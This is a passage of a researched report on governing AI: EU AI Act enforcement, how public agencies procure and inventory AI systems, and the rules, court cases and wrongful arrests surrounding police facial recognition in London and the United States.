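A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In August, Virkkunen said some makers of advanced models had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

The AI Office has practical reasons for starting this way. It needs companies to explain systems that few outsiders understand, and companies that expect a fine for every admission will admit less. A hasty first case could also be annulled in court, as the Italian authority's fine on OpenAI was, and the dispute over the testing exemption makes that a real danger.

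Critics worry that companies will conclude they have little to fear. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She wanted the small enforcement staff to focus on the few companies with the most capable models. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, called Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "silence".

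After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences. If the Commission moves slowly against OpenAI and Anthropic, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is being careful or yielding to American pressure.

Critics' complaint that enforcement is slow seems premature so far. The Commission sent its first formal questions within four weeks of gaining the power to send them, whereas the Irish facial-matching case took nearly four years. The critics have a stronger case about dialogue, because the AI Office had to use its legal powers to get more than the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered. Ireland's talks with Meta did produce better safeguards, but the Irish authority could have ordered Meta to stop. Companies have a similar reason to cooperate with the AI Office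 only if they believe it will do more than ask questions.

In November, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and others pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. Faster enforcement alone would not solve this problem. Written questions don't solve it either, because the company still describes its own conduct. To check the answers, the Commission would have to examine the models. The July regulation lets it demand the same access to a model that the company's own employees have, including to its weights, the numerical values it learned in training. It can also require the company to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

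## How public agencies buy AI and record what they use

The European Commission needs legal powers to examine a company's AI model, but a public agency considering a system can make access a condition of the sale. The agency does not have to show that the vendor has broken any law. If the vendor refuses, the agency can buy from another company or do without. Government purchasing, or procurement, therefore lets officials set terms for an AI system before it affects anyone.

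A contract can require the vendor to explain how it built and tested the system, to let the agency run its own tests, and to keep residents' data out of its training sets. It can also give the agency the right to stop using the system. These terms are hard to add later, once the vendor has the sale.

### The steps of a tender

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest look at how American cities buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. The employees described their jobs, walked through an AI purchase in their city and said what made such purchases difficult. The researchers also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. Most interviewees worked in IT or innovation departments,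 and a few were purchasing specialists. Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves.

The researchers found the cities through their own contacts. Large cities are over-represented, and no vendors or residents took part. Cities whose staff will discuss AI with academics are probably better prepared than most, so the problems below may be worse in other cities.

A purchase that goes through a full competition takes roughly these steps:

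1. A department describes what it needs. In some cities IT staff must approve the request, while in others they only advise.
2. Procurement specialists help the department publish a request for proposals, which sets out the city's requirements and its questions for vendors.
3. City employees score the proposals. In one city, evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three finalists for a live demonstration.
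4. Lawyers and procurement staff agree a contract with the winner, often starting from a template that one side's lawyers wrote.
5. In some cities, the city council votes on the contract.
6. The department uses the system and oversees the vendor's work.

Cities designed these steps for purchases of every kind, from pencils to school buses. They prevent corruption and save time, but they don't necessarily prompt anyone to ask the questions that matter for AI. IT reviewers usually check whether software is secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems, and they tend to assume it does what its programmers intended. A chatbot can pass all these checks and still give residents false information. One interviewee, whose team had recently bought a chatbot service without considering this risk, said inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor.

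Cities often had to sign a contract before they could use a vendor's paywalled system. Several employees later regretted the terms they had agreed to, after the system caused problems. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

Employees in cities whose rules already covered privacy or surveillance asked better questions. Kai, a privacy specialist (the study uses pseudonyms), asked vendors where their training data came from and whether people had consented, because her organisation was used to thinking about privacy. Employees in cities without such rules spoke more favourably about AI for policing and "smart city" projects.

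### Purchases that skip the review

Many AI purchases never go through a tender. City employees can usually buy anything below a certain price with a government purchasing card, at their own discretion. Olivia, a procurement director, said her city used price to "triage risk", reserving close scrutiny for the most expensive projects. This is sensible for office furniture, but price is a poor guide to the harm an AI tool can do, and AI projects can cost as little as the $5 one city spent on a generative AI pilot.

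Spending rules don't cover free tools. Adrian, an IT director, recalled a colleague who had used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, so the vendor could have received confidential city business or residents' information. Donated software can also bypass the spending rules, as when the data-analysis company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive-policing software as a philanthropic gift.

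A city can also "piggyback" by joining a contract that another government has already negotiated. This saves months of work, but the city often accepts the existing terms without adding any about AI. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city bought years earlier, so the city acquires AI without anyone there deciding to buy it. Employees in several cities struggled to switch off such features in office software they could not do without.

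Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process, but their nineteen interviews cannot establish a proportion, and cities that do not track card purchases lack the data to calculate one. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on vendor-controlled early warning systems, describes the same routes (cheap purchases, subscriptions and donations) but relies on earlier research. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that these routes exist in many cities and that reviewers often do not see the AI acquired through them.

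Some cities have closed part of the gap. Mari's city sends anything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review, which employees request through a form or ticket, whatever the tool costs. Reviewers decide how much time to spend on each system by sorting systems into low and high risk. "If it's low risk, I'll approve it, and you'll be on your way tomorrow!" one of them said. Sorting by risk is easier to defend than a price threshold because the reviewers are at least trying to measure the risk.

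### One tool bought in two ways

Suppose a city's housing office wants software that transcribes interviews with applicants and drafts a summary for the caseworker. If the software leaves out a disability or gets an income wrong, the applicant may lose a place on the waiting list. The city requires a tender for any purchase of $10,000 or more. A licence for all the office's staff would cost $60,000 a year and need a tender, but one caseworker could subscribe with a purchasing card for $30 a month ($360 a year) without one.

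| Check | Tender | Card, no central review | Card, with compulsory AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee compares rival products | Yes | No | No |
| IT staff check security | Usually | No | Yes |
| Someone asks about training data and errors | If the city has added such questions | No | Yes |
| City sees a demonstration before buying | Usually | No | If the reviewer asks for one |
| City negotiates how the vendor may use residents' data | Yes | No, the vendor's standard terms apply | Rarely |
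| Council votes | In some cities | No | No |

The software is the same in all three columns and makes the same mistakes. If 40 caseworkers each buy a subscription, the city spends $14,400 a year, which is above the threshold even though each purchase is far below it.

The AI review in the last column restores most of the checks, but not the city's bargaining power. A reviewer can reject a $30 subscription but probably cannot get the vendor to rewrite its terms. The review also happens only if the caseworker recognises the transcription tool as AI and asks for approval. Hana's city handled this problem best in the study, because it built its AI review into an online purchasing system that employees already had to use.

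### What vendors tell buyers

A tender lets officials question vendors, but vendors do not always answer. Interviewees in the seven-city study described vendors that would not say whether their training data included copyrighted material, whether they would train on the city's data, or how accurate their system was for different groups of people. The vendors often said this information was their intellectual property.

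The effect of a vendor's refusal to share information depended largely on the official's authority inside the city. In Rebecca's city, a formal policy made AI reviews compulsory. When a vendor told her that basic performance information about its model was "proprietary", she turned the product down. In other cities the AI reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had not met the city's standards. Some vendors were more helpful. One company was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city changed its usage policy to keep the drones out of places where they were inaccurate.

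Officials who do get an answer from a vendor may not know how to interpret it. Jennifer, a privacy manager, said her department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, but did not know which values were good. Vendors also test their products on their own data, so two vendors' accuracy figures are hard to compare.

After an agency buys an AI system, someone has to check that it keeps working. The vendor of a gunshot detector gave Hana's department neither performance results nor advice on how to produce them, so the staff invented their own measures. Some interviewees liked doing this work because vendors have little reason to report bad results. Others thought the vendor should do it. A contract that doesn't assign the work may leave no one responsible for it.

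### Clauses and questionnaires for buyers

Governments have tried to help buyers by drafting vendor questions and contract terms for them. San José's GovAI Coalition, which more than 600 American public bodies have joined, offers a vendor questionnaire, the AI FactSheet, and a set of contract terms, the Vendor Agreement. The terms require a vendor to prepare for and fix incidents, and to let the government monitor and audit the system. Both documents are voluntary, and most of the cities in the seven-city study planned to use only the parts they considered most important.

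Federal agencies have less choice. The Office of Management and Budget's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), White House memorandum M-25-22, covers contracts from tenders issued since the end of September 2025 and older contracts renewed from that date. Agencies must plan purchases with staff from different fields, such as law, privacy and IT, and test the products on offer as far as practicable. Contracts must bar vendors from training commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent, limit the cost of switching to another vendor, and allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly.

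The memorandum's most useful rule is that an agency testing a system independently must use data that it has chosen itself, that resemble what the system will handle in practice, and that the vendor should not be able to see. A vendor that has seen the test data can tune its product to pass, so hidden data give a much better idea of how the system will perform.

The European Union's clauses are voluntary too. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) carry a disclaimer that they do not reflect the Commission's official position. The Commission's accompanying web page, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, also offers a commentary and a light version for AI that is not high-risk. According to Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, the clauses were first drafted in September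 2023 and later revised to match the final AI Act. Public buyers can use them now to require documentation and human oversight by contract, before the Act's postponed high-risk duties begin.

However, the clauses leave the hardest parts to the buyer. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells notes in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that Article 8, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, leaves the requirements to two annexes, one blank and the other almost blank. The drafters expected technical standards to fill many such gaps, but the standards are late. The few buyers who can write good requirements themselves hardly need the clauses. Sanchez-Graells predicts that most buyers will instead negotiate the missing terms with vendors or ask vendors to propose them, and will end up accepting whatever suits the vendor.

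The American documents have the same weakness in a milder form. M-25-22 explains how to test a system but not how accurate it must be, and the GovAI Coalition deliberately leaves that to each city. No single figure would suit both a translation app and a gunshot detector, but a buyer with no technical training needs some guidance on what to require. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, so that officials could choose requirements instead of inventing them. He doubts that contracts alone are enough, though, and would have an independent authority approve AI purchases and certify the standards behind them.

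M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. Officials must decide whether a product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. If people use the word processor mainly for its AI features, the memorandum probably covers it. This test becomes harder to apply as companies add AI to ordinary office software. The features that city employees had struggled to switch off were of this kind.

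A newer federal clause goes further on this point. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, published it in autumn 2026, and it took effect on October 19. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with AI features. The government may test a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time. An earlier draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem.

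Industry also won concessions. The clause does not apply to AI that contractors use only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise, and it calls for vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure a model is accurate and objective. Vendors have seven days to report any "material change" that makes the system materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. They initially decide whether a change is material, much as providers under the EU AI Act initially decide whether their systems are high-risk. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts but do not have to.

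### Do these documents work?

The best evidence concerns the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that vendors answer about their products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), two researchers scored 39 completed sheets on a three-point scale for how much they disclosed. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Vendors answered the easiest questions best. Sixteen of the 39 sheets got the top score for explaining the product's purpose, while 22 got the lowest score for describing its training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

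Twenty-one of the 39 gave no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance but gave no numbers. The vendors that did report results had not used any publicly available test data, so a buyer could not easily check or compare the figures. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing".

Vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition publishes many of the sheets in a searchable registry, where competitors can read them, and vendors expect that freedom-of-information laws may make public anything they write to a government. Many vendors also build on another company's model and do not know what data that company used. Vendors hoped the registry would bring them customers, which helps explain why they promised to "revolutionize government operations" in answers about their systems. The coalition mainly checks whether the answers are complete, so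 it can accept confident answers that contain no useful information.

Vendors gave these sheets to the coalition rather than to a prospective buyer, so a city may get fuller answers during a real tender. One privacy specialist said a vendor had answered as well as it could because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. But the vendors in the seven-city study also withheld information from actual customers, sometimes by declining to complete the same FactSheet. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the sheet to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots or tests to judge the product. This seems right, though a city without the staff to read a FactSheet may be unable to run a pilot either.

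There is less evidence on the federal rules. Agencies had until December 29, 2025 to align their policies with M-25-22, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). FedScoop reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 44 AI contracts and agreements and interviewed procurement officials. GAO found that the selected agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, and warned that future buyers could "repeat avoidable, and potentially costly, mistakes".

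All 44 agreements predate the memorandum, so they cannot show whether its contract terms work. The finding about lessons matters more for the future. Agencies negotiate with many of the same vendors, and a procurement officer who knows what terms a vendor accepted elsewhere is in a stronger position. The memorandum ordered a shared online library for this purpose, but the library will help little if agencies do not record what they learn.

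### Inventories that leave systems out

An AI inventory lets auditors, journalists and the public ask about government systems they would otherwise not know about. Compiling one depends on employees noticing that they have AI and reporting it. In the seven-city study, one employee said their city had never bought anything related to AI, while colleagues said it had.

The New York State comptroller examined four agencies in an audit that ran to November 2024 and found that the state had no inventory of AI systems. According to Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*, the state's eight-page AI policy contained two sentences on managing bias. The Department of Motor Vehicles had exempted its facial-recognition software from AI oversight, although the state's technology office had determined otherwise. The prison service used AI to monitor inmates' phone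 calls under a contract that did not require the vendor to reduce bias. None of the four agencies had regularly audited its AI for accuracy.

The technology office then collected reports from agencies and published its first inventory on December 30, 2025. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) reports that 13 of roughly 100 agencies listed a total of 19 programs, from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. The motor-vehicle department listed two tools, but not the facial recognition it had used since 2010, which the comptroller had criticised months earlier. The State Police were not in the inventory, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI threat-monitoring service that another agency did list.

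Some of these omissions may have been legitimate. Agencies could ask the state to withhold a system for safety or privacy reasons, and the state has not said how many did. They also only had to report AI that "directly impacts the public", and agencies could reasonably disagree about whether software for sorting permit applications meets that test or is just an internal tool. As with null compliance under New York City's hiring law, an outsider cannot tell which omissions broke the rule. The head of the technology office told legislators he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be".

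Other systems were missing from the inventory because other organizations operated them. At least seven county social-services departments used AI chatbots that were not listed. One of the counties, Onondaga, said it would take part in the next round. The state's criminal-justice agency pays for police technology such as licence-plate readers, but it doesn't track the AI that grant recipients use. The technology office had decided that the agency itself used no AI.

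In 2023 New York's state comptroller criticised New York City's "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to AI, after an audit that included the police, the schools and child-protection services. The city published a plan that year with 37 actions, according to the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). But in a follow-up audit in August 2026, the comptroller's staff found that the city had only partially carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023. Officials still did not agree on a definition of AI, according to Smart Cities Dive's report on the follow-up audit.

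New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The technology office responded that its latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may have been reporting better or using more AI. The City Council has required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to examine these tools and take public complaints. By late summer, the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further.

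The federal inventory has a better reputation. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that federal agencies have clearer criteria, because they must consider whether a system could harm people's rights, privacy, health or safety. She also said their reports go through several stages of review. But federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, according to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, so even a well-run inventory will soon be out of date.

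### Who assesses the risk

In an impact assessment, which goes further than an inventory, officials describe what a system does, whom it could harm and how they will reduce the risk, preferably before they start using it. Federal policy requires agencies to complete one for "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is the primary basis for a decision with significant effects, such as who gets housing or a job. M-25-22 advises agencies to require vendors to supply enough information for the assessment. If vendors answer as they did on the FactSheets, officials will have to write little in the sections on data and accuracy or repeat the vendors' claims.

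Assessors also need to be free to reach unwelcome conclusions. In June 2026 New York State's technology office revised its guidelines so that agencies assess their AI largely on their own. It removed a provision that would have required some agencies, including the Labor Department, to conduct their assessments with the technology office. The Labor Department matches job seekers with jobs using Eightfold, a hiring platform that faces a lawsuit over potentially illegal screening. The department said that it had completed a risk assessment and that the platform complied with state policy. When a senator asked about such risks, the head of the technology office replied that the agencies "are responsible for taking the risk".

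This arrangement has some merit because the Labor Department knows its job seekers better than a central IT office does. But the department chose the product and would have to replace it if the assessment went badly. New York City has a similar problem, since its risk assessments are voluntary. California's agencies reported in 2025 that they had no high-risk AI, despite public controversy over several of their programs.

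A central office does not necessarily judge AI better than individual departments do. New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation is developing the city's process for assessing AI risk, and the consumer-protection department was supposed to consult it about software used in hiring. The office also built MyCity, an online portal for city services that has cost more than $100 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* concluded that the office had managed the project and its contracts poorly. A summary by the New York City Comptroller (2025) adds that an associated AI chatbot did not consistently give reliable information. The office disagreed with all the recommendations and adopted none.

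Governments could catch some omissions by comparing their inventories with their own purchasing records, as the reporting on the State Police and Dataminr did. For every software contract above a certain value, an auditor could ask the agency whether the product contains AI. This would work best for tenders, which leave the most records. To find the caseworker's $30 transcription subscription, the auditor would have to read the card statements, and a free account would not appear even there.

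## Police officers and the rules on facial recognition

An agency that has bought an AI system still has to decide when to use it and how far to trust it. With facial recognition, police officers choose where to use the software and whose faces to look for. When it reports a match, they choose whether to ignore it, talk to the person or make an arrest.

British courts have looked closely at the first decision, because British police forces heavily use live facial recognition, which matches faces as people pass a camera. The known wrongful arrests in the United States came from the second decision. They typically began with a retrospective search, in which police compare a stored image, such as a still from a shop's security video, with a database of photographs.

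### Why South Wales lost in court

A live system turns each passing face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of people on a watchlist. If the similarity score exceeds a preset threshold, officers receive an alert. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of such a system.

The European Convention on Human Rights lets police interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A force's published policy can count as law for this purpose, but not if it gives officers so much discretion that the outcome depends on their will rather than the rules. A lower court decided in 2019 that South Wales Police's rules on facial recognition met this standard, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020.

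*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a later High Court judgment, describes the two gaps that the appeal judges found. The first concerned who could be on the watchlist. Some categories were objective, such as people wanted on a warrant, but the force could also add "other persons where intelligence is required", which might mean almost anyone. The second concerned where the cameras could go. None of the force's documents set criteria for this, so officers needed only a proper law-enforcement purpose.

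The Court of Appeal left the police to write better rules. Bridges's lawyers had proposed strict limits, such as using cameras only where wanted people were reasonably likely to be and restricting watchlists to serious criminals at large. Neither court considered them necessary. A force could therefore comply with the ruling by adopting broad criteria, as long as they were clear.

### London's three use cases

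London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) adopted its current policy in September 2024, after a review in which it accepted that parts of the old one were not clearly expressed. The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations, which the Met calls use cases.

| Use case | Where cameras may go | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | A crime or missing-person hotspot, or access routes within about 300 metres | For crime, suspects in offences typical of the hotspot, suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts and some people under court orders; otherwise, missing people |
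| Protective security | At or near critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat | Among others, people with terrorism convictions, suspects in dangerous crimes and people banned from the area |
| Specific intelligence | A place where an eligible person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, missing or vulnerable people and some crime victims |

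To find crime hotspots, analysts divide London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days on which they occurred, then adjust for the hexagons around it. A hexagon can be a hotspot if either its crime rate or the rate at which crime is rising there is in the top quarter for the local police command area.

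Because hexagons are ranked within each command area, even the safest area has hotspots. A hexagon can qualify on either measure, so as much as half of an area could qualify if the quarter with the most crime and the quarter with the fastest rise in crime did not overlap.

An officer who wants to use the cameras must apply on a form and, for a crime hotspot, name the main kinds of offending there. The long list of possible offences includes theft, drugs, fraud and immigration offences. An authorising officer must then refuse the application unless the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, no less intrusive method would do, and the benefits fairly balance the effect on people's rights. Under the policy, officers should take particular care at protests and near sites such as clinics, schools and places of worship. A commander on the ground can stop the operation at any time.

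### A hunch or the force's experience

Shaun Thompson, who volunteers with young people in areas affected by violence, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged this policy in the High Court. They complained that it still let officers put cameras in virtually any crowded part of London. They accepted that the police may use live facial recognition, and they did not argue that the Met's use was disproportionate.

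They relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who first estimated that the hotspot rule allowed cameras in 85 percent of the Met's territory. After the Met objected that he had included back gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads, tracks and paths and got 62 percent. The Met itself estimated that hotspots covered 25 percent of London and that it could physically place cameras in only 7.6 percent. Apparently, Utley's 62 percent was a share of London's road space, whereas the Met used a share of the whole city, most of which a police van couldn't enter.

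The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because, as the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains, the reports dealt with the geographical reach or effectiveness of the cameras, while the question was whether the policy was lawful. The size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear or arbitrary.

In April 2026 Holgate and Farbey upheld the policy. They emphasised that an officer must meet all of its requirements: a permitted use case, a permitted location, a watchlist that follows the rules and a finding that the deployment is proportionate. South Wales Police had lacked clear criteria for both the watchlist and the location.

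The hardest phrase to defend was "operational experience", which the Met may use to identify a hotspot with or without crime data and intelligence. Thompson and Carlo called it opaque and subjective. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a British counter-terrorism power because it let an officer stop and search people on a hunch or "professional intuition", without having to suspect them of anything. Holgate and Farbey thought London's policy was very different. They read "operational experience" as the "specialist and corporate knowledge" of the Met and its officers, applied to the specific question of whether crime in a small area ranks in the top quarter.

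This distinction is reasonable, because an officer who has to write down reasons and persuade a colleague has less freedom than one who acts alone on the street. But individual officers write the force's experience into the form, and the authorising officer may have no independent way to check what they write. Lipsky's work on routines suggests that applicants would soon learn which wording gets approval. The judges could not tell whether this had happened, because the form they saw was blank.

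### What the judges did not examine

The court ruled on the Met's policy, not on how officers apply it. Thompson and Carlo pointed out that some watchlists from 2023 and 2024 contained exactly the same number of names, which suggested that the Met had reused a list in different places. The judges agreed that it might have, but said this was a question of how officers applied the policy. Each list held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, so it is hard to believe that officers weighed the case for including each person at each location.

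The judges also did not decide whether the Met's use of the cameras was necessary. They heard only "thin submissions" on whether the Met sends the cameras disproportionately to areas where ethnic minorities live, and they declined to speculate about permanent cameras. On the legal blog Inforrm, the law lecturer William Page called the discrimination point a missed opportunity. The policy tells authorising officers to consider the effect on particular groups, but Page doubts it would prevent a discriminatory choice of locations.

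Suspects in serious crimes and people wanted by the courts can be on a hotspot watchlist without any connection to the area. The judges said that adding these names makes no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by, but this is hard to reconcile with the National Physical Laboratory tests they cited. In those tests, the software wrongly matched about 1 passer-by in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 names, and about 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000. Longer lists produce more false alerts because each name is another chance for a mistaken match. The officers who choose the names therefore also affect how often their colleagues stop the wrong person.

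After the judgment, Carlo said she and Thompson planned to appeal, as reported in Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

### New law and new devices

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, promises a law on police use of facial recognition, a code of practice and an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the framework will apply to other public bodies.

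Under the proposed law, police could use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". This resembles the limit that Bridges's lawyers proposed, but "could" requires only a possibility. With 10,000 names on a watchlist, an officer could honestly believe that someone on it might be on almost any busy street. The test would rule out little unless Parliament required a stronger belief, or evidence for it.

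William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but listed many gaps. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new watchdog would have enough money. He had also seen practice differ between forces during recent live deployments. When he wrote the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

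The Met is expanding its use of facial recognition. It planned to mount cameras on street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). In November it began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers identify people on the spot with mobile devices, as Privacy International (2026) reported. CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by a company that sells face-comparison software, says officers check the photograph they take against about a million custody images. They have to explain why they are taking it but do not need the person's consent.

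The phones affect officers' discretion more than the extra cameras do. The 2024 policy covers a dedicated camera system, and the High Court relied on the policy's forms, authorising officers and chain of command. An officer with a phone presumably chooses whom to photograph without any of these. Other rules may limit that choice, but it still looks much more like the individual judgement that the European court objected to in 2010.

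### After an alert in London

Under the Met's policy, an alert alone is not sufficient grounds to arrest, search or detain someone. Specially trained officers compare the two images, consider whether something such as poor lighting could have caused the match, and decide what to do. The policy forbids them to treat a stop as automatic, but they are generally expected to speak to the person.

Thompson's own case shows how much officers can do without making an arrest. In February 2024, under the earlier policy, cameras near London Bridge matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned him, asked for his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he refused. Big Brother Watch's *facial recognition fight support the appeal* says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and officers also checked him for scars and tattoos.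 They let him go after seeing a picture of his passport and checking police records on his brother. The Met later paid him a settlement.

Such mistakes are rare in the Met's figures. From January to early September 2024, the system produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces. From January to 10 October 2025, it produced 12 false alerts. Big Brother Watch says the Met scanned 4.2 million faces that year. In four of the 12 cases, officers had no contact with the person, perhaps because they noticed the error or lost sight of the person in a crowd. In the other eight, the human check did not prevent officers from contacting someone the system had wrongly flagged.

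Part of the improvement probably came from a higher similarity threshold, which the Met raised in July 2024 from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people. Whoever sets it affects every later decision by officers on the street, much as the designers of the Dutch student-grant system did with their code.

Officers still have to decide what to do after a correct match. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to identify and stop 86 registered sex offenders, but arrested only seven of them, for breaching their legal restrictions.

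### Treating a match as a lead

American police departments with a facial recognition policy commonly say that a match is only a lead. A detective uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns photographs of people who look similar, often ranked by score. It can return a list even if the culprit is not in the database. The detective is therefore supposed to find separate evidence, such as a fingerprint, a phone record or a witness, before arresting anyone on the list.

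*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), found that many departments had not followed this rule. It obtained detailed records from 23 departments. Fifteen of these, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

Fifteen out of 23 departments is a high proportion, but a department counts among the 15 whether it made one facial-recognition arrest without other evidence or many, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of such arrests lacked other evidence. The 23 also cannot represent the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies, because the reporters could study only departments with usable records. Those that keep no records may well be less careful.

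The investigation found that American police had wrongfully arrested at least eight people after a facial recognition match. Reporters have since identified more. In April 2025, for example, New York police arrested a man for indecent exposure although he was about eight inches taller than the person the victim had described. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

### How Detroit police arrested Robert Williams

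The best-documented case is also one of the earliest. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The investigation then went wrong in several steps:

1. A contractor who worked on preventing theft for the shop reviewed the security video and gave a copy to the Detroit police.
2. The Michigan State Police searched a still from it against a database that included driving-licence photographs. The search produced an old licence photograph of Robert Williams.
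3. The state police sent this to Detroit with a warning that it was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.
4. A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor, who had seen the thief only on video. She picked Williams.
5. The police used her choice to obtain a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours before releasing him.

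The detective had formally followed the warning, because the warrant rested on a witness as well as the match, but the witness added almost no evidence. The software had matched Williams to the man in the video because they looked alike, and the witness, who had seen only that video, picked him for the same reason. The detective could have asked where Williams was on the day of the theft.

Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a facial-recognition result, or on a result followed directly by a photo line-up. Before they hold a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers and to review the cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

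The restriction on line-ups is the most useful part of the settlement. It forbids a common shortcut, going straight from a match to a line-up, and a supervisor or judge can check compliance from the case file. Describing a match as "a lead only" makes clear that it isn't enough by itself, but doesn't specify what other evidence a detective needs. "Independent and reliable" is still open to interpretation, and a detective in a hurry could try to satisfy it with weak evidence, such as the fact that the suspect lives nearby.

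### Untrained and unauthorised users

Many officers have used facial recognition without learning how it fails. In September 2023 the US Government Accountability Office reported that all seven federal law-enforcement agencies it reviewed had started using commercial or non-profit services without requiring training. Staff carried out about 60,000 searches while no training was required. The FBI recommended a course for one service, but only 10 of the 196 employees with access had completed it. An untrained agent may not know that a blurred image or a large database makes a false match more likely.

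In Sweden, police employees used a face-search tool that their managers had not approved. They used it on a number of occasions, and it came from Clearview AI, a company that several data-protection authorities fined. The employees acted much like the city worker who used the free transcription tool, but the consequences were more serious for the people they searched for. In February 2021 the Swedish data-protection authority fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) and ordered them to train their staff. The authority held the police force responsible, so the force could not avoid a penalty by blaming individual employees.

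### Arrests gained and records not kept

Police leaders reply that officers, not software, decide whom to arrest. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, told the Home Office that live facial recognition would catch many more criminals, with proper safeguards and "a real police officer making the final decision". In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), the Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, argues that policing will fail if it cannot "keep pace with criminals through technology".

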